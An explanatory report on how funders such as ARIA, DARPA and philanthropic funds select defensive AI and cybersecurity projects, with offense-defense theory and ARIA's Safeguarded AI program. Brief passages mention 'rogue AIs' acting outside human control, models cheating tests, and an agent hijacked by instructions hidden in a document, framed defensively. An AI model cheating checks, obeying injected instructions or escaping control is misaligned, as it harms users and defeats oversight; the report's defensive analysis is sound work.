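# How Funders Choose Projects for Defensive AI and Security Technology Programs

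## Grants, prizes and what it means to choose for defense

Governments, foundations and companies run defensive technology programs to fund tools that they hope will help the people who protect a system more than the people who attack it. The system might be a hospital network, a power grid or the software that runs the internet. Most programs that involve AI concern computer security, and some of their funders also pay for work on biological threats. Funders commonly choose teams through grant calls, inducement prizes and philanthropic funds.

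### Three ways of choosing

In a grant call, a funder publishes a description of the work it wants and its selection criteria for ranking proposals. Teams submit proposals, and the funder chooses among them before anyone has built anything. Who makes the final decision varies. At Innovate UK, the British agency for business innovation, independent assessors review each application and a panel of funders makes the final decision, according to UKRI's *How we make decisions*.

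The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency for high-risk research, relies much more on one person. Each program director designs a program and recommends which projects to fund, under a procedure described in ARIA (2024). An applicant first sends a concept paper of at most three pages, and reviewers encourage or discourage a full proposal. The program director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside the agency, then score each full proposal on every criterion and as a whole. A reviewer's final score is an overall judgment, not a sum or an average, and no reviewer can pass or fail an applicant. ARIA expects good proposals to be strong on some criteria and weaker on others. After discussing the proposals with the reviewers, the director drafts a portfolio of the projects that together would best serve the program and defends it at a selection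 meeting. ARIA's chief executive approves the final list.

ARIA's program in this field, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59m, according to its program page. It runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that program director Nora Ammann rewrote in May 2026. The program uses formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. ARIA wants AI to do the slow work of finding such proofs for software and machinery that society depends on. In the original thesis of early 2024, ARIA put more emphasis on showing that frontier AI could work in critical industries behind a mathematical "gatekeeper", and on building agreement that powerful AI should be used only in that way. Ammann writes that the emphasis changed because AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected and international agreement on gatekeepers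 came to look less likely. In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20m call for cybersecurity projects.

In an inducement prize, the funder promises money to whoever best meets a stated goal, and the organizers choose winners by measuring the finished work. The United States government used such a prize for the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to find and fix flaws in important software with AI. The contest began on 9 August 2023 with the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran the contest, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided models and expertise. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help.

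The prize money rose from almost $20m at the launch to $29.5m by the end of that year. That total included $7m for small businesses, $14m for the seven best teams in the August 2024 semifinal, and $8.5m for the August 2025 final (DARPA, 2025). The health agency ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and committed another $20m to reward top performers and help bring the tools into use in medical devices, hospital IT and biotech equipment (DARPA, 2024).

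DARPA published its scoring algorithm in *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023), eight months before the semifinal, and asked outside engineers to comment on it. It then ran nearly 40 systems against the same set of challenges, and the seven with the highest scores advanced (DARPA, 2024). Teams earned points for finding flaws and repairing them accurately. In a contest like this, the funder exercises its judgment when it writes the scoring rule. Once the rule is public, the organizers cannot favor an entry because they think it would help defenders more, unless the rule includes a term for that. They can still attach conditions to the prize, as DARPA did when it required finalists to agree to release their systems as open-source software.

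Philanthropic funds usually work from applications, as grant calls do, but with a looser brief and fewer people. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that backs research on emerging technologies, invited security projects in its *Request for Proposals* and put its total grants at $4.5m to $5.5m a year. Its staff read each application for fit and quality and send the strong ones to technical advisers. Its current call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, uses the same two-step review and typically awards grants of $30,000 to $100,000.

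The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and some other donors, uses a more unusual method. Several "recommenders" each estimate, for every application, how much good additional money would do at each level of funding (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). One might judge that the first $100,000 for a project would do a great deal of good and the next $100,000 half as much. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and allots money according to each one's estimates. This preserves disagreement, since a project can win money even if only one recommender rates it highly. Twelve people took part in the 2025 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). For the main track of its 2026 round, the fund planned on six recommenders and $10m to $20m in funding.

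Some donors act alone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for speeding up defensive, decentralized and democratic technology, an approach he calls d/acc. Early in 2026 he set aside 16,384 of his own ether, worth about $45m, for open and verifiable hardware and software, according to Open Source For You's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Puts $45M Into Open Source Privacy*. He intends to spend it over several years.

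AI companies run similar funds, often giving support in kind. OpenAI started with a $1m cybersecurity fund that gave out support in increments of $10,000. It later committed $10m in credits for its models in *Trusted Access for Cyber*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that the AI Safety Fund, a joint effort, gave more than $5m to 11 grantees in one round, after calls that included biosecurity and cybersecurity.

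The selection procedure affects how much an outsider can learn about why a project won. Anyone with the scores and the rule can retrace a prize decision. Grant calls have public criteria, but at ARIA the director justifies the selection internally. A small fund may publish little beyond lists of its interests and winners.

### The offense-defense balance

Whether a project is good for defense depends on how it changes the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. The balance can differ between fields and can change over time within one.

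The usual view in computer security is that attackers have the easier job. According to ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the defending side has to protect every way in, whereas an attacker can do great damage after getting through just one. Suppose a network has 100 entry points and each has a 99% chance of holding against a determined attacker, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold is only about 37%. Raising each to 99.9% increases that chance to about 90%, while closing 80 of the entry points and leaving the rest at 99% increases it to about 82%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real entry points are not independent (a flaw in a shared library opens many at once) and a well-run network has further barriers behind each one. But they show two different things a funder could pay for, strengthening entry points and reducing their number.

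ARIA attributes attackers' advantage to the way people now write software, and it is betting that this advantage can be removed. An attacker wins by finding an input that pushes a program into a state its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify every permitted behavior and prove that the program stays within it, no such input exists. These proofs have required too much labor to be common. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA expects AI to find proofs with far less labor, and nobody needs to trust the AI, because a small separate program can check each proof.

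ARIA limits this claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to running code. That excludes phishing, misconfigured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of those losses to other defenses. A proof covers only what the specification covers, so ARIA is also hiring a team of professional attackers to try to break the results.

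### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both attackers and defenders, as a tool that finds flaws in software can. ARIA reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high-severity. Mozilla can use such a list to fix the browser, but a criminal who found the same flaws first could use them to break in.

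Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a tool that finds software flaws depends on what else each has to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a flaw takes anyone 10 units of effort, turning it into a working attack takes 5 more, and writing a repair and getting users to install it takes 30. The attacker needs 15 units and the defender 40. If a new tool cuts the effort of finding the flaw to 1 unit, the attacker's total falls to 6, a cut of 60%, and the defender's to 31, a cut of less than a quarter. Both sides benefit, but the balance moves toward attack. If the tool also writes and tests repairs, so that the defender's second step falls from 30 units to 5, the defender's total is also 6, and the defender has gained much more than the attacker. Two tools that both belong under "vulnerability discovery" can therefore shift the balance in opposite directions.

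Who gets access to a tool also matters. A company that gives a flaw-finding tool only to the maintainers of widely used software gives them a head start. Open release also helps maintainers whom no funder would have thought to contact, but it helps attackers too. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which announced the contest's winners, reports that four of the seven finalists had already published their systems. It quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, as saying the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". He may be right, because the systems write patches and well-funded attackers may already have had comparable tools. But the open license cannot secure that edge, because it lets anyone run the code.

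### Three questions for a funder

Explicit offense-defense reasoning, in the sense that matters for judging these programs, is a written argument about attackers and defenders on which a funder bases its choices. Three questions test for it:

1. Does the funder say how the technology changes costs for attackers and for defenders?
2. Does it consider attackers using the result?
3. Does it use the answers to choose between projects?

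A funder can call its whole field defensive and still have to choose among the projects in it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is launching a $1M Cybersecurity Grant Program*, OpenAI's first security fund would not consider offensive projects, and OpenAI stated a strong preference for practical applications in defensive cybersecurity. A team building a tool to find flaws and a team building one to write patches could both describe their work as defensive and practical, so these criteria would give no reason to prefer one over the other. The Foresight Institute listed AI-assisted vulnerability discovery first among the security work it wanted to fund. There is a good case for funding such tools, but a funder has to make it, and it will be stronger for some proposals than for others.

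Ranking projects by defensive effect takes more work. The funder would have to estimate, as in the calculations above, whose costs the flaw-finder and the patch-writer would each lower and by how much, how soon attackers would have had the same thing anyway, and who could get access to it. These estimates are rough, but a reviewer who has to write them down must notice that a flaw-finder that makes no repairs depends on someone else to do the slow part.

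Funders can answer some of the questions and skip others. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA fully answers the question about costs, but only for the program as a whole. Its argument that proofs favor defenders applies to nearly every proposal for proven software, so the ranking has to come from the call's later criteria, such as how many other systems a component protects. OpenAI addresses attackers in its usage rules, which forbid even approved security users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorization. For its $10m in credits, it looks for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws. That record is some evidence that recipients will use the models for defense, but little evidence of what happens when a recipient publishes the resulting tool.

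Published documents also omit some of funders' reasoning. A program director at ARIA or a recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund may carefully weigh how a project affects attackers and defenders without publishing that analysis, so the lack of a published argument does not prove that nobody made one. But if a funder never wrote down which costs a project should change, an evaluator three years later has no prediction to check.

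## Arguments for funding defense first, and the rule of choice they imply

A funder who wants to write down a prediction about attackers and defenders can draw on more than two decades of theory. Philosophers, international security scholars and Vitalik Buterin have all argued about which technologies society should develop first. A program director has the narrower problem of choosing among proposals, and the theory needs some work before it helps with that.

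### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, the world probably cannot stop someone from developing it, because there are many independent powers and surveillance is limited. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but it is useless against a machine that copies itself in the wild, since a single breach could be fatal. People can, however, influence how fast each technology arrives and sometimes the order. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

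The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) addressed research funders more directly in *Differential technology development*. They cite low-emission energy as a precedent, because societies have advanced it ahead of other technologies to limit climate change. They recommend doing the same for defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes that reduce risk. A vaccine is defensive, a better containment system for a laboratory is a safety technology, and a harmless microbe that can replace a dangerous one in experiments is a substitute. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology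 will do and can change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They offer it as one way to generate options, which policymakers should then weigh on broader grounds.

The clearest lesson for funders is to pay for protection that has to exist before the danger does. Bostrom's remark about commercial potential concerned bans, but it also applies to grants. If a technology is so profitable that nobody can stop it, a grant for it does little more than make it arrive sooner.

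Neither work tells a funder how to compare a large defensive gain that carries some risk with a small one that carries almost none. Few grantmakers can do much to slow a technology down, though the economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) suggests that slowing has value. In the model, a harmful technology can become safe as people invent fixes and write rules, but this never happens faster at larger scale and may happen more slowly. Scaling up slowly therefore leaves more time for fixes. If that assumption is right, defensive funding helps most before the dangerous technology is widespread. In the first version of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues held that their approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread. Both claims can be true, since late funding can do less good than early funding and still be worthwhile.

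### d/acc

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) in response to a manifesto that called for faster technological progress through free markets. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead in the right direction. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and that solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate moved engineers, companies and governments to work on them. These cases are good evidence that deliberate effort can change what people build, but weaker evidence that a funder can pick the right thing to build, because the harm was already well understood by the time the money arrived.

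In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin asks for technologies that shift the offense-defense balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power. He applies this to physical, biological, cyber and information defense. Air filtering, for example, reduces infection whoever is in government and gives a would-be attacker almost no advantage. Buterin wants tools that are by nature more useful for building and protecting than for destroying, so that safety doesn't depend on good people being in charge.

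Buterin disagrees with Bostrom here. Bostrom wrote that a development that helps offense and defense equally is neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it, in which case it is an advantage over potential enemies. A defense ministry could use that exception to justify a tool that helps attackers as much as defenders. Buterin's argument rules out the exception, because he thinks the center is often the source of the risk. A funder therefore has to decide whose attacks count before it can estimate the harm from attackers using its work.

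d/acc also favors projects that markets neglect. A tool with no central point of control is hard to charge for, and Buterin concludes that many important open-source projects need continuing public or charitable support. Some philanthropic funds now cite d/acc in choosing what to support.

The d/acc idea gives little help when its own values conflict. Restricting a flaw-finding tool to software maintainers favors defense, while releasing it openly favors decentralization, and d/acc provides no way to weigh the two. It also provides no way to compare the value of an air filter with that of a piece of verified software.

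Defenses may also arrive too late. The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they said, accelerating good technology will not be enough, and someone has to slow dangerous technology too. In response, Buterin considered legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. For a grantmaker, the criticism implies that a defense ready in two years may be worth far more than a better one ready in ten.

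### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Whether a technology favors defense can also depend on how much attackers and defenders have already spent. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, where they asked what happens to attackers' prospects when both sides invest more. Bostrom and Buterin mostly write as if a technology either favors defense or does not.

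Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

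They then apply the reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. In their model, a system has a fixed number of flaws. Each side finds a random selection, independently of the other, and finds more in proportion to its effort. A flaw that the defender has found is useless to the attacker. So:

expected zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

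If a system has 100 flaws (an invented number) and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 10 × 0.9 = 9 zero days. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 50 × 0.5 = 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. Starting from 10 each, a tool that made both sides five times as productive would nearly triple the attacker's stock. It would have to make them more than nine times as productive to leave defenders better off than at the start. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

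The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover everything. That seems unlikely with missiles, because interceptors interfere with each other when enough of them are fired. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, on average 2 of 10 missiles get through, or 20 of 100. More spending on both sides then helps the attacker indefinitely.

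By this reasoning, it is better to fund a tool that finds nearly every flaw in one widely used library than one that makes everyone slightly better at looking for flaws everywhere. Who has access to the tool also matters a great deal. If it raises the number of flaws the defender finds from 10 to 50 while the attacker still finds 10, the expected number of zero days falls from 9 to 5. Shared tools can also help the defender. If both sides use the same tool and find the same 50 flaws, the attacker has no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favors the defender, and they thought automated tools might produce more of it than human searchers do.

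The model does not show where on the curve real software lies. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation "ambiguous", and they expect defenders to gain decisively only if they can find the large majority of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones. The basic pattern holds when their appendix relaxes several assumptions, such as independent discoveries. But the model treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, and so omits the slow work of repair. A funder that pays only for finding flaws may therefore wait much longer for automation to favor defenders than the curve suggests. ARIA instead bases its claim that cyber can be made to favor defenders on proofs.

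### A rule for comparing projects

Taken together, these arguments call for three estimates about any project: how much it protects, how much it helps attackers, and how much of this would have happened without the money. One formula combines them:

net value = (1 − c) × (D − A)

D is the harm that the project prevents, after allowing for adoption. If a component would prevent 500 units of harm with full adoption, but only a tenth of those who need it will install it, D is 50. A is the harm that attackers add by using the result. Both must be in the same unit, such as expected losses over five years. The counterfactual, c, is the chance that the same work would have happened anyway.

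The numbers below are invented, and the two projects cost the same.

| | Flaw finder | Verified component |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (D) | 100 | 50 |
| Harm added by attackers' use (A) | 40 | 2 |
| Chance it would have happened anyway (c) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D − A | 60 | 48 |
| Net value | 18 | 38.4 |

The flaw finder prevents twice as much harm as the proof project, and it still prevents more after subtracting the harm attackers do with it. It ranks lower because security companies and AI developers would probably build something similar anyway, whereas few customers pay for proofs.

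Changing one input at a time shows which estimates the ranking depends on. The flaw finder ranks above the verified component if its c falls below 0.36, so a funder who believes that no company would build it should choose it. Eliminating misuse would not change the ranking, because the flaw finder's net value would still be only 0.3 × 100 = 30. The verified component ranks below the flaw finder if its D drops below 24.5, which would happen if slightly fewer than half the expected users installed it. A reviewer with one day for these two proposals should study the market for flaw finders and who has promised to use the component, and leave the details of the safeguards for later.

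The formula's simplifications can mislead. If projects differ in cost, the funder should divide each project's result by its cost before ranking. Work that "would have happened anyway" would usually have happened later, so c is often best read as the share of a tool's useful life that would have come without the grant. If a grant makes a tool available a year and a half sooner, and the tool then has five years before it is obsolete, 3.5 of those years would have come without the grant, and c is 0.7. One project's value can also depend on another's, as when one tool finds flaws and another writes patches for them, so a funder choosing a portfolio has to apply the formula to combinations as well as to single proposals.

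### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses, since nobody knows that attackers will cause 40 units of harm with a tool that does not exist yet. Scholars of war have had a similar argument for decades. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond to critics who said the balance could not be measured. They define it as the ratio between what the attacker must spend on forces to take territory and what the defender has spent. That ratio is easier to estimate for armies, whose price is roughly known, than for software.

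A better reply is that a funder needs only the order of the projects, which can be right even when the estimates are far off. If c is between 0.5 and 0.9 for the flaw finder and between 0.1 and 0.4 for the verified component, the flaw finder's net value is between 6 and 30 and the component's is between 28.8 and 43.2. The order reverses only if c is near 0.5 for the flaw finder and near 0.4 for the component. When the net value ranges overlap heavily, the funder at least learns that the rule cannot decide between the projects.

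Buterin's reply is to ask the easier question of whether one project contributed more than another to a particular outcome, and by how much. He cites a well-known study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, which suggests that they cannot put sensible absolute values on large goods. In his "deep funding" scheme, each juror gets a small random sample of comparisons between projects, competing AI models fill in the rest, and the final allocation uses the mix of models that best agrees with the jurors. A security funder could use the comparisons without the models, by asking reviewers which of two tools would do more for hospitals. The bird study does not show that experts make such comparisons well, so a funder would have to check their answers against later results.

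The rule does not require a funder to separate offense from defense, because a project can have a large D and a large A at once. This answers critics who doubt that the two can be separated, since the same program finds flaws for both sides. But the critics have a point about c. The formula uses one value for both sides, and attackers and defenders may differ in what they would have had without the grant. Suppose that criminals have a 0.9 chance of getting an equally good flaw finder anyway, and underfunded maintainers have only a 0.4 chance. Then the tool's value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 56, which is higher than the verified component's. If the chances are reversed, its value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.6 × 40 = −14, and the funder should not build it. People who disagree about releasing security tools often disagree about these two chances, and a funder of dual-use work should estimate them separately.

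A shift toward defense also does not always make the parties better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace cheaply. They do worst when neither offense nor defense has a large advantage, because deterrence takes heavy spending and any wars are large. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but short and less costly. A technology that reduced a large offensive advantage to a balance between the two would therefore leave both states worse off. This should concern a defense agency more than a foundation that protects hospitals, since hospitals do not deter criminals by arming themselves.

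Buterin notes that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE", which is evidence that the label attracts projects that do not deserve it. He also takes seriously the criticism that public-goods funding rewards what sounds good and favors insiders. Quadratic funding adds more matching money to projects with many small donors, so teams have to campaign for attention, and software hidden inside other programs gets little funding. A panel of experts makes popularity less important, but then friendships with the panelists count for more.

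Requiring estimates of D, A and c helps against this, because a slogan provides none of them. But a team that wants money will overstate adoption, and it has no reason to imagine how a criminal would use its work. Someone with experience of attacking systems should therefore estimate A, and someone who knows what companies already plan to build should estimate c. Applicants can dispute the figures but should not write them.

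The rule is weakest for early research. A mathematician who improves methods of automated proof cannot say who will use them in fifteen years, so any value for D or A would be made up. Long-range judgments of this kind have not held up well. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting because it could help against many other dangers, though he recognized that it was dangerous too. Twenty years later, Sandbrink and colleagues named AI among the emerging technologies whose risks their approach might help to reduce.

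A funder can accept this objection and still use the rule for most of its budget. It could set aside a fixed share for basic research and choose those projects on scientific merit, rejecting only the ones with an obvious and serious use in attacks. It can then apply the rule when a team returns for money to turn a result into a tool, because by then it can ask users about adoption and have a red team try to misuse a prototype.

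## Call documents: ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

ARIA published its first plan for Safeguarded AI in February 2024. By May 2026 it had rewritten the plan, cancelled its largest award and opened a call for cybersecurity proposals. It gave reasons for these changes, so outsiders can check which of the three estimates it used when choosing projects: how much a project protects, how much it helps attackers, and how much of the work would have happened without the money.

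### The gatekeeper plan

The first program director, David Dalrymple, began ARIA's original thesis by describing a weakness in how developers test AI. They ask a model a fixed set of questions and count the unsafe answers, or they have skilled people try to provoke one. These tests can reveal problems, but finding none is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because users can prompt it in far more ways than testers can try. Dalrymple wanted an upper limit on the probability of harm that would hold in every situation a system might plausibly face.

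He proposed to get it with a "gatekeeper". For an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, for example, engineers would first work with other AI systems to write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as harm. An AI would then search for a proof that the balancing system keeps the probability of harm below the limit, and a simple program would check the proof. If the check failed, a more cautious backup system would take over.

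The main threat in this plan was the AI system itself. Dalrymple wanted specifications to focus on harm the system might cause from within, which leaves out harm from a criminal who breaks into the grid's computers. However, he expected AI with guarantees to eventually help defend society against "rogue AIs", meaning AI systems that act outside human control.

He also hoped to change what rival developers of advanced AI believe. In his simple game, each of two players chooses between AI with guarantees, which is slower and at first less profitable, and ordinary AI, which has a higher risk of a catastrophic accident. He estimated that people currently expect AI with guarantees to take 30 years and to earn 3% as much as ordinary AI in the meantime. With those expectations, neither player would choose it. If they expected 13 years and 6%, each would choose it if confident that the other would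 too. The program was meant to produce the evidence that would change their expectations.

Dalrymple therefore looked for applications that would make convincing demonstrations. The science had to be settled, so that the difficulty came from the number of interacting parts, and versions of the problem had to range from trivial to very hard. Operators had to have an existing method to compare against. Unreliability had to be the reason AI was not already in use, and success had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. An area's exposure to attack did not matter. Electricity grids and clinical trials both qualified, although a hostile state has much more reason to attack a grid.

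### Criteria in the early calls

ARIA ran separate calls for the parts of this plan. For theory, it intended to fund mathematicians to work on one or two problems each, let them change direction every few months, and judge them largely by how much they built on one another's results. The theory work did not involve attackers, which is reasonable for research so far from any use.

For applications, ARIA offered £5.4m to about ten teams in August 2024, and the best of them could later compete for more than £8m. It published six criteria:

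- The project could be transformative and adds something unique to the portfolio.
- The approach differs from what others are already funding or developing.
- The plan, costs and timetable are clear and realistic.
- The team has identified major ethical, legal and regulatory risks and can reduce them.
- The team knows the problem well and wants to solve it.
- The project benefits the UK.

The second criterion is a rough test of whether the work would happen without ARIA's funding, since work that others are already funding probably would. The fourth could cover misuse by attackers, but ARIA did not mention attackers, and an applicant could satisfy it by discussing privacy law.

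ARIA also excluded a kind of work that it now funds. It called verified software "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper, but left it out because AI researchers already thought such software possible and valuable, and ARIA exists to change what people think is possible. It invited software specialists to get in touch about harder physical problems and said it was planning another call. ARIA based the exclusion on how much difference it thought its money would make, which implies that a defensive technology can be too widely accepted to need that money. But researchers can agree for years that something is valuable while nobody funds it at scale, as happened with formal verification.

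ARIA used the same six criteria in October 2024, when it offered £3.4m to social scientists to work out how the public could help set acceptable levels of risk and how organizations that build such systems should govern themselves. ARIA's examples of decisions that need good governance included whether to run experiments that might leak "powerful malware", but the criteria for ranking proposals did not include that danger.

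In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2m for software in which people and AI would write specifications and check proofs. It would not fund ordinary AI products or safety work without formal, quantitative guarantees. ARIA planned to judge teams by user reviews and by whether they met the theorists' requirements, and to decide after a year which should continue. Security was a required feature of the software, which had to use hardened cryptography to keep outsiders from reading or altering the stored models.

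ARIA took misuse most seriously in its calls for machine learning, which led to the largest award, £18m for a single organization, almost a third of the program's budget. The winner would train AI to write the models, find the proofs and produce the systems that the proofs covered. A method that makes AI reliably meet any specification can also make it meet a harmful one, and Dalrymple had warned in the thesis that success would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" while reducing accidents. In April 2025 ARIA described the work as potentially dual-use and made governance and security a central selection criterion, alongside technical ability. The organization would need a sound process for deciding what to release and security good enough to stop the methods from spreading irreversibly. ARIA offered up to five teams money to prepare full proposals and reserved the right to choose none of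 them.

The final call followed in June 2025. ARIA excluded for-profit companies, and universities that wanted to host the work directly, because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants had up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organization, such as who would sit on its board and how staff incentives would serve its mission. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. For one technical question, they had to predict how much their own work would improve their measures of progress, while allowing for general progress in AI. This is close to a counterfactual estimate.

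These calls are the program's clearest case of ARIA choosing based on what attackers might do with a result. But the criteria dealt with who could be trusted with a dangerous capability. ARIA did not ask applicants to show that the capability would help defenders more than attackers.

### The cancelled award

ARIA did not award the £18m. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought many of the abilities the award was meant to produce would "come online soon by default". When he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team, the chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and the chief executive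 agreed.

This decision depended on whether the work would happen without ARIA's funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of this was 0.3 when ARIA planned the award and 0.9 by the autumn of 2025. The share of the project's value that depended on ARIA would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.1, making the award worth a seventh as much at the same price. Few funders publish a reversal of this kind. ARIA had published the final call only five months before the decision, which shows how quickly such estimates can become outdated in AI.

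If these abilities are developed anyway, however, they will come without the governance and security that ARIA had demanded. ARIA gave up its influence over one organization that would have had them. That was probably a small loss, because one nonprofit with £18m could not have kept the methods scarce once large AI companies had them.

In the interview, Dalrymple gave only the speed of AI progress as the reason. Nora Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, succeeded him as director, and in the May 2026 thesis she added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18m, which was meant for secret work, to tools that it releases openly. Dalrymple hoped AI companies would use those tools to train their models, because a model that must prove its code correct in all cases has fewer ways to cheat than one that must pass tests.

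Ammann starts from a different problem, which is that AI can write software much faster than people can check it, and that the same gap will open in engineering and science. She keeps the requirement that applications could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. She chooses cybersecurity as the first focus because the need is urgent and verified software has already survived serious attacks in DARPA's HACMS program. The change was under way before she took over. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections used to run over dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

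### The case for proofs

The cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026 contains ARIA's fullest argument about attackers and defenders. It depends on the ability of a proof to cover every possible input, which testing usually cannot do. Suppose a server copies each incoming message into a space that holds 256 bytes. An engineer can test it with millions of messages, but even a 16-byte message has 2¹²⁸ possible contents, and an attacker needs only one that nobody tried. In formal verification, the engineer writes a rule, such as "the server never writes outside those 256 bytes." A person or an AI then constructs a proof that the code obeys the rule, and a small program checks each step. If the proof passes, no message can make the server break that rule.

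ARIA argues from this that the attacker's advantage is "an artefact of how we currently build software". Today defenders repair one flaw at a time while attackers look for the next, but a proof removes a whole class of flaws at once.

The obstacle has been the labor that verification requires. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA expects AI to reduce this labor and cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Language models wrote code and a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one verification language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. Newer models probably do better. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it does not measure how well AI can decide what a program ought to do.

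ARIA also wants teams to extend proofs from source code to compiled code and processors. A proof about source code can miss flaws that the compiler introduces, and even a proof about compiled code can miss flaws in the processor. As AI makes attacks on these lower layers easier, defenders will have to verify them too. Engineers often lack a precise description of a processor to start from, because manufacturers specify its behavior in prose documents hundreds of pages long.

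The claim covers only "pure cyber", which excludes phishing, misconfigured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA also excludes physical side channels, such as a chip's power use, which can leak secrets. It argues that proofs would still help with these problems, because defenders could focus on fewer kinds of attack.

### What ARIA wants to fund

ARIA set aside £20m for three to six blue teams, at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one red team, at £2m to £3m. Each blue team builds a piece of security software and proves its key properties. ARIA looks for components that all traffic or all requests must pass through, that protect many other systems, and that have a credible route into use. The team must be able to state a meaningful specification, the attacker it is defending against, and the assumptions that remain. ARIA also wants targets to become more ambitious as AI improves, ideally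 with early versions that are useful on their own.

One of its examples is a verified server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. The attacker is assumed to have no account but to be able to send the server any bytes. The team would prove that malformed input cannot corrupt memory and that the server opens a session only after a valid login, assuming that the cryptography and the operating system are correct. Another example is a runtime for AI agents, software that controls which files and tools each agent can use. ARIA assumes that an attacker has already taken over the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The team would prove that the agent still cannot exceed its permissions.

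SSH and the agent runtime are both good targets by ARIA's criteria, and choosing between them would be hard. Almost every server uses SSH, and ARIA points out that one flaw can expose millions of machines, but administrators would have to replace software they already trust. The agent runtime has far fewer users today, though it might be easier to adopt because agent software is still new. ARIA doesn't say how to weigh reach against ease of adoption, so the program director has to forecast how many organizations will run agents in a few years and how many administrators would switch SSH software.

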